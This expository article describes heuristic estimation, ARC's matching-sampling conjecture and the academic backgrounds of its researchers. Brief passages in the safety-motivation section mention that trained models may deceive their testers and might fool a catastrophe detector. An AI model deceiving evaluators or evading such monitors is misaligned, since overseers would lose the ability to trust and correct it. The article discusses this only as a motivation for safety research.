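# Mathematical backgrounds of researchers working on heuristic estimation

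## Heuristic estimation and the group that works on it

Heuristic estimation is an area of mathematics and theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of algorithms). When mathematicians and physicists cannot solve a problem exactly, they often estimate the answer from the reasons they have, then revise it when somebody points out something they overlooked. Researchers in heuristic estimation want an algorithm that does the same. Most of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which hopes to use such algorithms to predict the behaviour of neural networks. On 20 September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer.

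### Estimators and proof checkers

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines its central object, the heuristic estimator, by comparison with a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns true, false, or, if the proof is not valid, a question mark. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments, which are chains of reasoning that support a best guess and that a later argument may overturn. It always returns a probability, even when the set is empty. The input is a set because a single heuristic argument does not settle a question as a proof does. If Alice has a reason to think the statement true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator must weigh both. The definition extends to any quantity with a numerical value, such as the number of primes in a range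 or the average output of a circuit.

Most of these arguments rest on the rule that, if X and Y have no known link, the average of their product is roughly the product of their averages, or E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y]. Likewise, the probability that two events both happen is roughly the product of their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in a 2012 blog post. Their addition was to ask for a program that could apply it.

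### The twin-prime estimate

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, or roughly one in 14 when N is one million. The exact chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, but one can presume the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives 1/(ln N)², or about one in 191, which implies about 5,240 twin prime pairs below one million. This first estimate is about 36% lower than the true count of 8,169, which is listed in *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

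Part of the shortfall comes from divisibility. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. That doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. For two unrelated numbers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2, it is only 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 on division by 3. The ratio of 1/3 to 4/9 is 3/4. The ratio is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it approaches 1 for larger primes. The product of all these factors, including the initial 2, is about 1.32, which is twice the constant 0.66016 that The Prime Pages' *twin prime constant* gives. This raises the estimate to about 6,920.

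The figure of one in 191 is right for numbers near a million, but smaller numbers are prime more often, and near 1,000 the same formula gives one in 48. Integrating the density 1/(ln t)² from 2 up to N, instead of using its value at N throughout, brings the estimate to 8,248 according to The Prime Pages' *Twin Primes*, which is 79 pairs, or about 1%, too many. At ten billion the same formula misses by 1,262 pairs out of 27.4 million. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured the formula in 1923, and *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) gives statistics that support it for numbers as large as 10^600. Nobody has proved the formula, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

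The first step of the same reasoning, applied to pairs x and x + 1, again gives about 5,240 pairs below a million. Pushed further, the reasoning gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The correction factor for the prime 2 changes from 2 to 0, which makes the whole estimate 0. There was no sign of this in the first calculation. Christiano and colleagues say that the probabilities in such an argument cover uncertainty from chance but not the possibility that somebody will notice a link between the two events.

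A number theorist sees immediately that parity matters here, but it is much harder to write a rule that would make a program accept that correction and reject bad ones. Suppose the program let an argument establish any true property of the primes and then treated the primes as random apart from that property. Someone could lead it to any conclusion by choosing the right property. The 2022 paper therefore posed the open problem of finding an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing and rejects spurious ones.

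The paper also listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and that repeating an argument changes nothing. Even natural candidates lack some of these properties. One candidate takes the midpoint between the best provable upper and lower bounds. Suppose nothing can be proved about two statements, A and B. The midpoint rule then gives each of the four combinations (both true, neither true, only A true, only B true) a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must hold. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

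### Sampling and mechanistic estimates

Monte Carlo sampling also always returns a number. It estimates the average output of a computation by running the computation on random inputs and averaging the results. This requires no insight into how the computation works, and it is very hard to outperform.

Sampling does poorly on rare events. Finding out by sampling whether a circuit outputs 1 with probability 2^-256 or 2^-512 would take about 2^256 runs, which no computer will complete, while an argument about the circuit's structure might distinguish the two quickly. Arguments from structure can also mislead, as they did with the primes. Christiano and colleagues work through a three-input circuit in which treating every gate as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, or about 0.47, when the true probability is 0.25. The estimate is wrong because it ignores the fact that two of the gates share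 an input.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls estimates "mechanistic" when they come from the workings of a computation. Mike Winer, in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), says that the group has no clear definition of the term. The usual explanation is a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. His example is a function that equals +1 when a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, averaged over all numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion). If its values at 100 points add up to 20, sampling divides by 100 and returns 0.2. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the values are +1 half the time and that distinct values have no bearing on each other. The 100 points are then no evidence about the rest, so the mechanistic method divides 20 by 2^30 and returns almost exactly zero. The points may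 be random in both cases, and the methods differ only in how they extrapolate.

This strictness is a disadvantage when, for example, a function returns 1 on every input. Sampling reveals the pattern within a few runs, but a mechanistic estimator that starts from an expected average of zero must keep returning nearly zero until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. ARC is betting that such a reason always exists and is short. This is a form of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical regularity has an explanation.

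### Why a safety group wants such estimates

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the intended use. A developer has a model and a second program, a catastrophe detector, that labels each of the model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average label is the probability of a catastrophe, and the developer wants to train the model until that probability is negligible. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18, and measuring it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

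The multiplication is the presumption of independence again, and it carries the same danger. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator fit for this purpose would have to take in every such link, and in a trained network the links may be far too complicated for a person to follow. ARC accepts this. It wants explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to read, perhaps as long as the network itself, and does not expect anyone to understand them. (It also sets aside, for separate work, the problem that a clever model might fool the detector.)

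Sampling can miss rare behaviour, and Winer gives another reason to distrust it. Training has shaped a model's parameters to look good to its testers, and quite possibly to deceive them, so a model's good behaviour on the tested inputs is weak evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

In plain words, the matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing cost. The fuller statement in *Competing with sampling* concerns a function M with parameters θ (for a neural network, its architecture and its weights) that takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

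1. G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running M on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output. This is the error that a sampler would expect from 1/ε² runs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The context stops the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could in a first version without context. There are a great many possible contexts, so an explanation of limited length cannot hold all the answers.

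In the example of the three conditions, heuristic estimation beats sampling by a factor of hundreds of billions. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some computations have no structure that an estimator could use. If an average depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512 of them, both methods have a squared error of around 1/512. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling, even in cases like that, will do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure.

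The principle is that an explanation exists, but an explanation is of no use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also has a stronger version, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time that the training takes. Neither version can currently be proved or refuted, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but people can check whether a particular estimator beats sampling on a particular kind of network. ARC reports success for multilayer perceptrons (simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed function applied to each coordinate) with random weights, using a method called cumulant propagation. Random weights are the easy case, though, and a developer would want to test a trained network.

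### ARC from 2021 to 2026

Paul Christiano announced ARC in April 2021 as "a new non-profit focused on intent alignment research" (Christiano 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). Intent alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what the people using them want. Early in 2022, ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. The paper on the presumption of independence came out later that year.

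ARC also had a team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. This team split off into a separate nonprofit and announced its new name, METR, in December 2023. Older ARC staff lists can therefore include people who did not work on heuristic estimation.

ARC's research changed direction in 2025, when it adopted outperforming random sampling as the benchmark for its mechanistic estimates. Until then, according to *Competing with sampling*, ARC had wanted such estimates but had no benchmark for calling one good enough. Hilton was executive director at the time. Christiano, who had meanwhile worked on AI evaluation for the US government, returned to the post in August 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research.

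In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the odds below even that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He told a reader that one of the main arguments against joining such a project is that existing safety methods may well be able to scale, in which case the danger lies in applying them badly. These are one person's guesses about his own organisation, but they suggest that what ARC needs from a researcher could change quickly.

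### Evidence about backgrounds

Five kinds of evidence bear on what people in this field had studied: job notices, career records, papers, prize contests and first-person accounts. A job notice shows what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted on a certain date, but not whom it went on to hire. *ARC is hiring!*, from early 2022, sought one or two researchers to join the existing two. Career records show what people studied, though not how much of it they used. Papers show the tools used, but a reader usually cannot tell which author supplied them or when that author learned them. Prize contests let outsiders attempt the problems without a job at ARC, and they provide information only about those who entered. First-person accounts are the best source on how people learned. One example is *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor who spent two weeks there and had known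 ARC by its reputation for unusually abstract work. Few people write such accounts, and those who do may not be typical.

The fields ARC asked for, the fields its people came from, and the fields whose tools its work used can differ. Hilton's doctorate is in set theory, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The estimators that ARC developed while he ran it in 2025 rely on cumulants and Hermite polynomials, which come from probability and analysis. Readers therefore can't infer ARC's job requirements from his degree, or his degree from ARC's algorithms.

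## What the Alignment Research Center asked of applicants, 2021 to 2026

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first advertised for researchers, it mainly wanted people with ideas about AI alignment. From 2023 it put more weight on a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. It has recruited through its own job notices and through MATS, a nonprofit that pairs research fellows with mentors. None of the notices gives the number of applicants or compares successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

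### Algorithms and counterexamples, 2021–22

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its first hiring notice in late 2021, to fill posts in early 2022. It was then working mainly on eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI system to report honestly what it believes. ARC's researchers would propose an algorithm for this and then look for a counterexample, a situation in which it would fail. ARC most wanted people who were excited about proposing both algorithms and counterexamples.

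It also listed four things that would make someone an especially good fit:

- They were creative, and perhaps already had ideas for solving the problem, even ideas that did not work.
- They had experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalizing concepts.
- They knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science.
- They had thought a lot about alignment, especially the alignment of very powerful systems.

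ARC wanted broad knowledge because it often took its test cases and counterexamples from mathematics and computer science. That would favour someone who knew a fair amount about many subjects over someone who knew one subject deeply. ARC did not require any of the four. It welcomed people with no research experience, or with experience in another field, and encouraged anyone in doubt to apply.

### A strong theoretical background, 2023

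By the next round, ARC had published its paper on the presumption of independence and was working mostly on heuristic arguments. ARC explained in its notice for 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, that this research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It therefore had "more of a need for people with a strong theoretical background" than before, and it gave as examples mathematics, computer science and physics, which the first notice had not mentioned.

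In 2023, as in 2022, ARC did not require applicants to have worked on alignment. In 2022 it had favoured applicants who had thought about alignment for a long time, but in 2023 it left this out, so a mathematician who had never thought about AI could fit the description well.

ARC suggested that people judge their fit by looking at its research problems. Its examples ranged from some purely mathematical matrix completion problems, which it considered unusually difficult and self-contained, to an informal blog post about gliders in the Game of Life. (The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it.) Much of the work was somewhere in between, such as fixing the known problems with cumulant propagation, the method ARC later used on random networks. Researchers doing that kind of work may have to decide what would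 count as a solution before looking for one.

ARC compared the daily work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. It broke problems into smaller ones, which researchers worked on mostly alone, talking to an adviser perhaps twice a week. Everyone, including new members, also helped decide what the group should work on next, which would have been less familiar to someone with a doctorate in either field.

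One reader with an interest in such problems replied to the notice that the 2022 paper had posed open problems without showing that the answers would be useful or interesting, and that nobody cares about plenty of open mathematical statements. The reader found it hard to say why anyone should drop their current work for ARC's problems, except out of trust in a plan that ARC had not yet explained. ARC called this a reasonable opinion and replied that it needed to make its case publicly now that it was hiring again. As the exchange shows, it can be hard to recruit people on the strength of their mathematics alone, because they usually have other good problems to work on.

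### A second stream for machine learning, 2025

ARC had paused hiring by January 2024. Its next application form, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, dates from 2025 and has two streams. The first again asked for a strong theoretical background in a field such as mathematics, physics or computer science. The second asked for some theoretical background and some experience of empirical machine learning. ARC had added machine learning to its list of fields in which it was encountering concrete problems, and its recent papers included one on estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models.

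ARC may never have made much use of this second stream. It was still designing the stream's interviews when it paused hiring in April 2025, planning to reopen around August. By February 2026 ARC was advertising for visiting researchers on the Effective Altruism website, and the listing had no separate stream. Machine learning experience was now a plus but not required, as it is on ARC's own hiring page.

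ARC gave no reason for the change, but it fits the group's shift in 2025 to trying to outperform sampling. Much of that work concerns networks with random weights, which a theorist can study without training a large model. From 2023 to 2026, ARC continued to ask for a strong theoretical background, with the same three fields as examples.

### The MATS fellowship

According to *MATS Autumn 2026 fellowship*, the programme offered ten weeks of research, a stipend of $5,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. ARC's researchers mentor one group of fellows, which MATS calls a stream.

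The requirements for this stream are more detailed than those in ARC's own notices, and they became looser over time. An earlier version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* required a mathematics background at the level of a strong mathematics major at a top-20 university. By May 2026, MATS also accepted a background in physics or computer science at that level. In the latest version, MATS treats theoretical computer science and the theory of machine learning as optional extras.

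| Requirement | Earlier version | May 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical maturity | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Undergraduate-level background | Mathematics | Mathematics, physics or computer science | Mathematics, physics or computer science |
| Research without formal problem statements | Essential | Preferred | Preferred |
| Theoretical computer science or machine-learning theory | Preferred | Preferred | Optional |
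| Theoretical physics | Preferred | Preferred | Not listed |
| Basic machine-learning engineering | Preferred | Preferred | Optional |
| Good communication on technical topics | Not listed | Essential | Essential |
| Interest in ARC's wider research agenda | Not listed | Essential | Essential |

"Mathematical maturity" usually means being at ease with proofs and abstract definitions, whether a student learned to handle them in algebra, analysis or another subject. Together with the undergraduate standard, it implies that ARC was willing to teach fellows the particular mathematics they needed, or to let them learn it as they went.

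The most surprising change is that ARC no longer treats skill at research without formal problem statements as essential. It once did, because its researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalize a problem. The work still seems to require this skill, so ARC may have decided that few undergraduates can demonstrate it before they start, or that a mentor can make up for its absence. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three.

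The undergraduate level is a minimum for a fellowship that is partly training, so these requirements don't establish the standard for a job at ARC. The fellowship can also lead to employment, and all three versions require fellows to be potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027.

The projects are mostly theoretical. A fellow might develop an algorithm for estimating a network's average output, or find a counterexample to an algorithm somebody else proposed. The second task is close to what ARC wanted from applicants in 2022. A smaller number involve experiments or philosophical questions about how ARC's methods would help align an AI system.

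### Number theory and the fields ARC named

None of these notices mentions number theory, even though the standard example of a heuristic argument is about primes. MATS's *George Robinson* describes the closest case, a separate fellowship stream in London. Robinson, a former ARC researcher, offers projects on mechanistic estimation and on heuristic explanations for mathematical statements. He was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory, but he asks applicants for almost the same background as ARC does and doesn't require number theory.

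The absence of number theory from the notices is weak evidence that it is unhelpful, because they do not mention algebra, probability or combinatorics either, and "mathematics" covers all of them. They omit probability even though ARC's recent estimators depend on it. ARC did, however, single out theoretical computer science, first in 2023 as a source of its concrete problems and later as a preferred background for MATS fellows. A reader of the notices alone could conclude that theoretical computer science was the most useful specialism, but would learn very little about which parts of mathematics were useful.

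### From the test to a permanent post

Selection began with interviews. In the 2021 version of its first notice, the Alignment Research Center planned to interview applicants and then pay them to do a day-long sample of work. A later version had a two-hour remote interview followed by a day at the office. In 2023 ARC put a written test first, and it kept the same steps for theorists in 2025:

1. Applicants spent three hours at home on a test of mathematics and computer-science puzzles.
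2. They had a 30-minute phone call about non-technical matters.
3. They spent a day being interviewed at ARC's office.
4. Most of those who passed could expect to come as visiting researchers for one to three months before ARC considered them for a permanent post.

People do well on a test like this if they can recognise a useful idea quickly and carry it through without mistakes. It also lets applicants without a famous university or a list of papers on their CV show their ability. ARC told a prospective applicant in 2023 that the questions were generally easier than those in mathematical olympiads (competitions for school students) and should be accessible to graduates with a relevant background. At that level, the test is probably better for identifying people who lack the basic skills than for finding the best researcher among those who have them.

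Three hours of puzzles cannot show whether someone can work for two months on a question that has no agreed formulation. The person who sets a puzzle knows its answer, but part of the difficulty in ARC's 2022 open problem was saying what counts as a good heuristic argument. The test also cannot show whether someone will abandon a failing idea in time or work well with others. ARC told the same applicant that it cared more about research ability than about solving self-contained problems against the clock, that it also looked at past research, and that research ability is very hard to assess.

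ARC addresses this with a visiting period. Over several weeks, the group can watch someone do the actual job, and the visitor can find out whether they like it. By 2026 ARC was offering visiting posts all year round, typically for ten weeks, and most members of its team had started in one. It was still willing to hire people directly into permanent posts, but the requirements were significantly higher. In 2023 and 2025 it had expected to hire directly only people whose research record was easy for others to judge.

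A long trial makes formal qualifications less important, because ARC does not have to predict from a degree how someone will perform. It may also deter some people, since ten weeks in Berkeley is easier for a doctoral student with a free summer than for a professor with teaching duties or a parent of small children. ARC was flexible about the trial's length, and in 2023 and 2025 it was open to some remote or part-time work, but it preferred people who could come to the office.

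ARC expected in 2023 to invite about half of its visitors to stay, and in 2025 to invite between a third and a half. Without a count of visitors and offers, nobody outside ARC can check these forecasts or tell what share of visitors it kept. ARC's theory team had three permanent members in 2023 and four in 2025, and ARC had five full-time researchers in September 2026. That net gain of two doesn't show how many people left, such as Mark Xu, who was on the permanent staff in 2023 but not on the list in September 2026. It also doesn't show whether any visitors turned down an invitation.

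### Hiring plans in 2026

When Paul Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, he expected ARC to grow rapidly. In *Returning to ARC* he advertised two non-research jobs. The chief of staff would run hiring, among other things. The automation lead would be an engineer who would build tools for ARC's researchers, obtain access to AI models and computing power, and automate as much of the group's technical work as possible.

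Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed what was almost certainly the same automation post that month, with a deadline of 1 September and a salary of $200,000 to $600,000. ARC had offered most researchers $150,000 to $400,000 in each of its notices from 2022 to 2025. The automation post's duties included building AI systems for "challenging mathematical research tasks" and testing new models as they came out. The board's description is AI-generated, so its details may be slightly wrong. ARC evidently wanted AI to do some of the mathematics as well as the routine programming, which could change what it needs from human mathematicians.

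Christiano also promised another hiring round for researchers "in the next few months" and invited people to register their interest in the meantime. There is no clear sign that this round had opened by early December. ARC's hiring page announced on 3 December that the research team was hiring, but it had begun with the same words in May, before Christiano made his promise. The page may also have been out of date, since it described automation engineers as people ARC might hire at some point, although Christiano had advertised for an automation lead in August. As of 12 November, none of the latest posts on ARC's blog announced a new round.

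In December, ARC advertised its usual visiting post of about ten weeks on its hiring page. According to ARC, most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. ARC did not specify a degree or a branch of mathematics.

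## What the researchers and their collaborators had studied

At least 18 people have done research at or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the field of their highest degree is public for 11 of them. Seven of the 11 studied theoretical computer science, two pure mathematics, one physics and one statistics. None trained as an analytic number theorist, a specialist in the distribution of the primes, although people sometimes say that heuristic estimation drew on researchers from that field.

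### Eighteen people and their fields

Nine of the 18 people are current or former staff researchers, and the other nine are collaborators or visitors. Each person counts once, under the field of the highest degree that they or an institution has reported. People who are still studying for a doctorate, or who mention one without saying they finished it, count under its field. The count excludes board members and operations staff. A blank cell means that no reliable record exists, though the person may have a degree.

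| Name | Role at ARC and dates | Field of highest degree | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founder, 2021; executive director again from August 2026 | Statistical learning theory | Ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team; technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Jacob Hilton | Executive director in 2025; vice president of research in 2026 | Set theory | Language models and interpretability at OpenAI |
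| Eric Neyman | Intern, 2022; researcher in December 2025 | Theoretical computer science | Combining forecasts; auctions |
| Victor Lecomte | Visitor, summer 2022; researcher in 2025 and 2026 | Theoretical computer science | Circuit lower bounds |
| Mike Winer | Collaborator in 2025; full-time by September 2026 | Physics | Quantum chaos; glasses |
| Wilson Wu | Full-time researcher in September 2026 | | Compact proofs; singular learning theory |
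| Mark Xu | Researcher in 2022 and 2023; not on the September 2026 list | | |
| George Robinson | Former researcher | Algebraic number theory (doctoral student) | Independent research in London |
| David Matolcsi | Researcher, late 2023 to early 2025 | | |
| Scott Aaronson | Collaborator by April 2025 | Theoretical computer science | Quantum computing; AI safety at OpenAI |
| Andrea Lincoln | Collaborator | Theoretical computer science | Fine-grained complexity |
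| Daniel Reichman | Collaborator | Computer science and applied mathematics | Theoretical questions about AI |
| Jiawei Li | Visiting researcher, summer 2025 | Theoretical computer science (doctorate in progress) | Complexity of search problems |
| Joe Benton | Worked on formalizing heuristic arguments | Statistics (doctoral student) | Theory of diffusion models |
| Gabriel Wu | Collaborator or visitor | | |
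| Zihao Chen | Collaborator or visitor | | |
| Jacob Stavrianos | Collaborator or visitor | | |
| Michael Sklar | Collaborator or visitor | | |

The totals by field are:

| Field | Staff | Collaborators and visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Pure mathematics | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Statistics | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No reliable record | 3 | 4 | 7 |

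Christiano says his Berkeley doctorate was in statistical learning theory, which studies how much data someone needs before they can trust a conclusion about cases they have not seen. Aaronson, who taught Christiano when he was an undergraduate at MIT, says the doctorate was in quantum computing under Umesh Vazirani. Christiano may have changed subject partway through, since he was also working part-time on AI safety. Both subjects are part of theoretical computer science, so he counts as a theoretical computer scientist either way. Reichman's classification is less certain because his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute covered applied mathematics as well as computer science, according to Stanford University's *Daniel Reichman*.

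The seven missing records matter more than these two doubtful ones. Theoretical computer science's share of the 18 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the seven people studied it, to 78%, if all of them did. Pure mathematics would overtake it only if at least six of the seven were pure mathematicians. Among the staff, theoretical computer science leads pure mathematics by only one person, so most of its apparent lead comes from the academics around ARC.

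These 18 careers are also not independent. Christiano was Aaronson's student, Li is Aaronson's student now, and Aaronson began working with ARC after Christiano founded it. Without Aaronson and Li, the count for theoretical computer science would be five out of nine. People tend to recruit from the circles they know, and a group whose founder came from complexity theory would probably have met many complexity theorists whether or not they were the best people for the work.

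Hilton's career shows that a person can do this research without a doctorate in computer science or probability. But without knowing the fields of the unsuccessful applicants, we cannot tell from this sample whether one field prepares people better than another. If two-thirds of the applicants were theoretical computer scientists, a team with the same proportion would not be evidence that they were better at the work.

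### The staff from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Research staff | Known visitors and collaborators that year | Fields of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano, Xu | Neyman, Lecomte | Theoretical computer science 1, no record 1 |
| Mid-2023 | Christiano, Hilton, Xu | | Theoretical computer science 1, pure mathematics 1, no record 1 |
| Late 2025 | Hilton, Neyman, Lecomte, Wilson Wu | Winer, Li, Aaronson | Theoretical computer science 2, pure mathematics 1, no record 1 |
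| September 2026 | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer | | Theoretical computer science 2, pure mathematics 1, physics 1, no record 1 |

The late 2025 row comes from profiles such as MATS's *Eric Neyman* and includes only people MATS presented as ARC researchers around then. It could be incomplete, since Xu and Robinson both left ARC sometime before September 2026 and either may still have been there in late 2025. Matolcsi joined and left between the dates of the second and third rows.

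Job titles also don't fully show who was doing the research. Before Christiano returned as executive director, the Alignment Research Center published a post whose author described joint work with him, Wilson Wu, Robinson, Winer and Lecomte. Christiano was evidently contributing to the mathematics while he held no position on the research staff. Winer's role in the group grew. MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike)* describes him as a "research collaborator", and in December 2025 a visitor still knew him as a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an ARC affiliation. Nine months later he was one of five full-time researchers.

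His arrival is the only clear change in the mix of fields. He appears on the rosters about two years after ARC first named physics in a hiring notice. By then the group had turned to networks with random weights, a kind of problem physicists have long experience with. This is limited evidence of a broader shift, since one appointment in a group of five moves a field's share by 20 percentage points.

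Neyman and Lecomte both came to ARC in 2022 as doctoral students in theoretical computer science and were on its staff three years later. They and ARC knew each other's work before they committed to ARC's research. Christiano was from the same field, and the theorists he already had some connection with were the natural people to ask first.

### Doctoral work and its bearing on heuristic estimation

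Neyman's doctoral research is the closest to what a heuristic estimator is supposed to do. In his 385-page thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), he explains that restrictions often prevent people from forming a perfectly accurate belief, but that it is still important to form a reasonably accurate one. He proves results about when they can. His page, *Eric Neyman*, lists the restrictions as limits on information, communication and computation, together with the strategic behaviour of experts.

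Besides working within the limit on computation, a heuristic estimator has to combine arguments from different people. Neyman had studied a version of that problem too. One of his papers with his adviser, Tim Roughgarden, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022), is about pooling the judgments of experts whose information partly overlaps. That task differs greatly from heuristic estimation, because someone pooling forecasts can use each expert's number and ignore the reasons behind it, whereas ARC's estimator has to take in the reasons.

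ARC may also have influenced Neyman's thesis. In 2022, more than a year before he defended it, he interned at ARC and wrote the paper on the presumption of independence with Christiano and Xu. He then hurried to finish his doctorate so that he could work on AI alignment.

Lecomte received his doctorate from Stanford in 2025, under Li-Yang Tan, after working mainly on circuit lower bounds. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and a lower bound is a proof that no circuit below a certain size can compute some function. This is close to ARC's subject matter, since the 2022 paper used circuits as test cases and a neural network is itself a fixed sequence of simple operations. But to prove a lower bound, Lecomte had to fix a function and rule out every small circuit for it, whereas at ARC he would be given one particular circuit or network and asked what it does on average.

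Lecomte's doctoral field led him to ARC, but he changed direction before finishing the degree. According to *Victor Lecomte*, his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, he visited ARC in the summer of 2022. He dates his turn towards "slightly more useful things" to 2023 and says that it involved some learning theory and algorithms. His publication list, also titled *Victor Lecomte*, has papers from both areas, including *Incidental Polysemanticity*, on neural networks, in 2023 and one on the hardness of binary search trees in 2024. By the time he graduated, he had also written a paper with Christiano, Hilton and Xu on detecting backdoors.

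Winer's thesis, *Spectral Statistics, Hydrodynamics and Quantum Chaos* (2024), is about chaotic quantum systems. A confined quantum system can have only certain energies. In a chaotic system, the full list is usually too complicated to be useful, so physicists study statistical patterns in the gaps between consecutive energies. This is somewhat similar in spirit to ARC's work, because the physicist gives up on the exact answer and asks what a typical system of that kind would do, but it has no obvious connection with predicting a network's output.

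The other part of Winer's doctoral research is much more clearly connected to what ARC does. His *Curriculum Vitae* describes work on spin glasses, which are models of many small magnets whose random interactions pull them in conflicting directions. Physicists usually calculate what a typical set of interactions would produce, rather than solving for a particular set, and ARC asks much the same question about networks with random weights. Winer began connecting spin glasses to neural networks while still at the University of Maryland, where he wrote *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (2024) with Richard Barney and Victor Galitski. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Michael Winer*, his field there is statistical physics, and much of his work is on glasses and their relation to such subjects as holography and deep learning. In 2025 he gave talks on heuristic estimation of network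 outputs at Yale and at the City University of New York.

Hilton's doctorate, in set theory, is the hardest to connect with the work. Set theorists study infinite collections, including how large they are and what the axioms imply about them. ARC's problems concern finite computations and approximate answers, and training in set theory does not teach how to estimate the average output of a network. The mathematical maturity that ARC now asks of its fellows would carry over, though.

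Between set theory and ARC, Hilton worked at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws, according to MATS. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's performance improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Fitting one is already an attempt to predict what a network will do, although the prediction comes from a curve fitted to past measurements and not from the network's workings. Hilton therefore knew a good deal about the systems ARC wanted to explain when he joined, so his career is only weak evidence that a doctorate in a distant field is enough by itself.

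Wilson Wu's degree is not on record, but his earlier research was already close to ARC's. MATS's *Wilson Wu* mentions compact proofs and singular learning theory. A compact proof uses an understanding of how a network works to guarantee something about its accuracy without checking every input. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. MATS calls both alternative approaches to interpretability. Wu therefore arrived with experience of the problem, which a count of degrees would not show.

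### Number theorists

Three of the researchers have had some involvement with number theory, but none of them took a degree in its analytic branch. The twin-prime estimate does belong to that branch, and Christiano and colleagues credited the rule behind it to Terence Tao, who is a distinguished analytic number theorist, among other things.

Robinson is the only one who studied number theory for a doctorate, and he specialised in the algebraic branch. Algebraic number theorists study the structure of number systems that extend the ordinary integers, often to understand which equations have solutions. Analytic number theorists use calculus to estimate quantities such as the number of primes in a range. The University of Oxford's *George Robinson* lists his interests as arithmetic geometry and algebraic number theory, with reading on the Langlands conjectures, p-adic L-functions and Iwasawa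 theory. He helped to teach courses on algebraic geometry, algebraic curves and Lie algebras. The two branches overlap, and L-functions in particular matter to both, but little on this list would have trained him in the kind of estimate that gives the density of twin primes.

Neyman and four co-authors published a paper in the *Journal of Number Theory* in 2019, well before he finished his doctorate. The journal publishes work in both branches, and one early paper is not enough to call him a number theorist.

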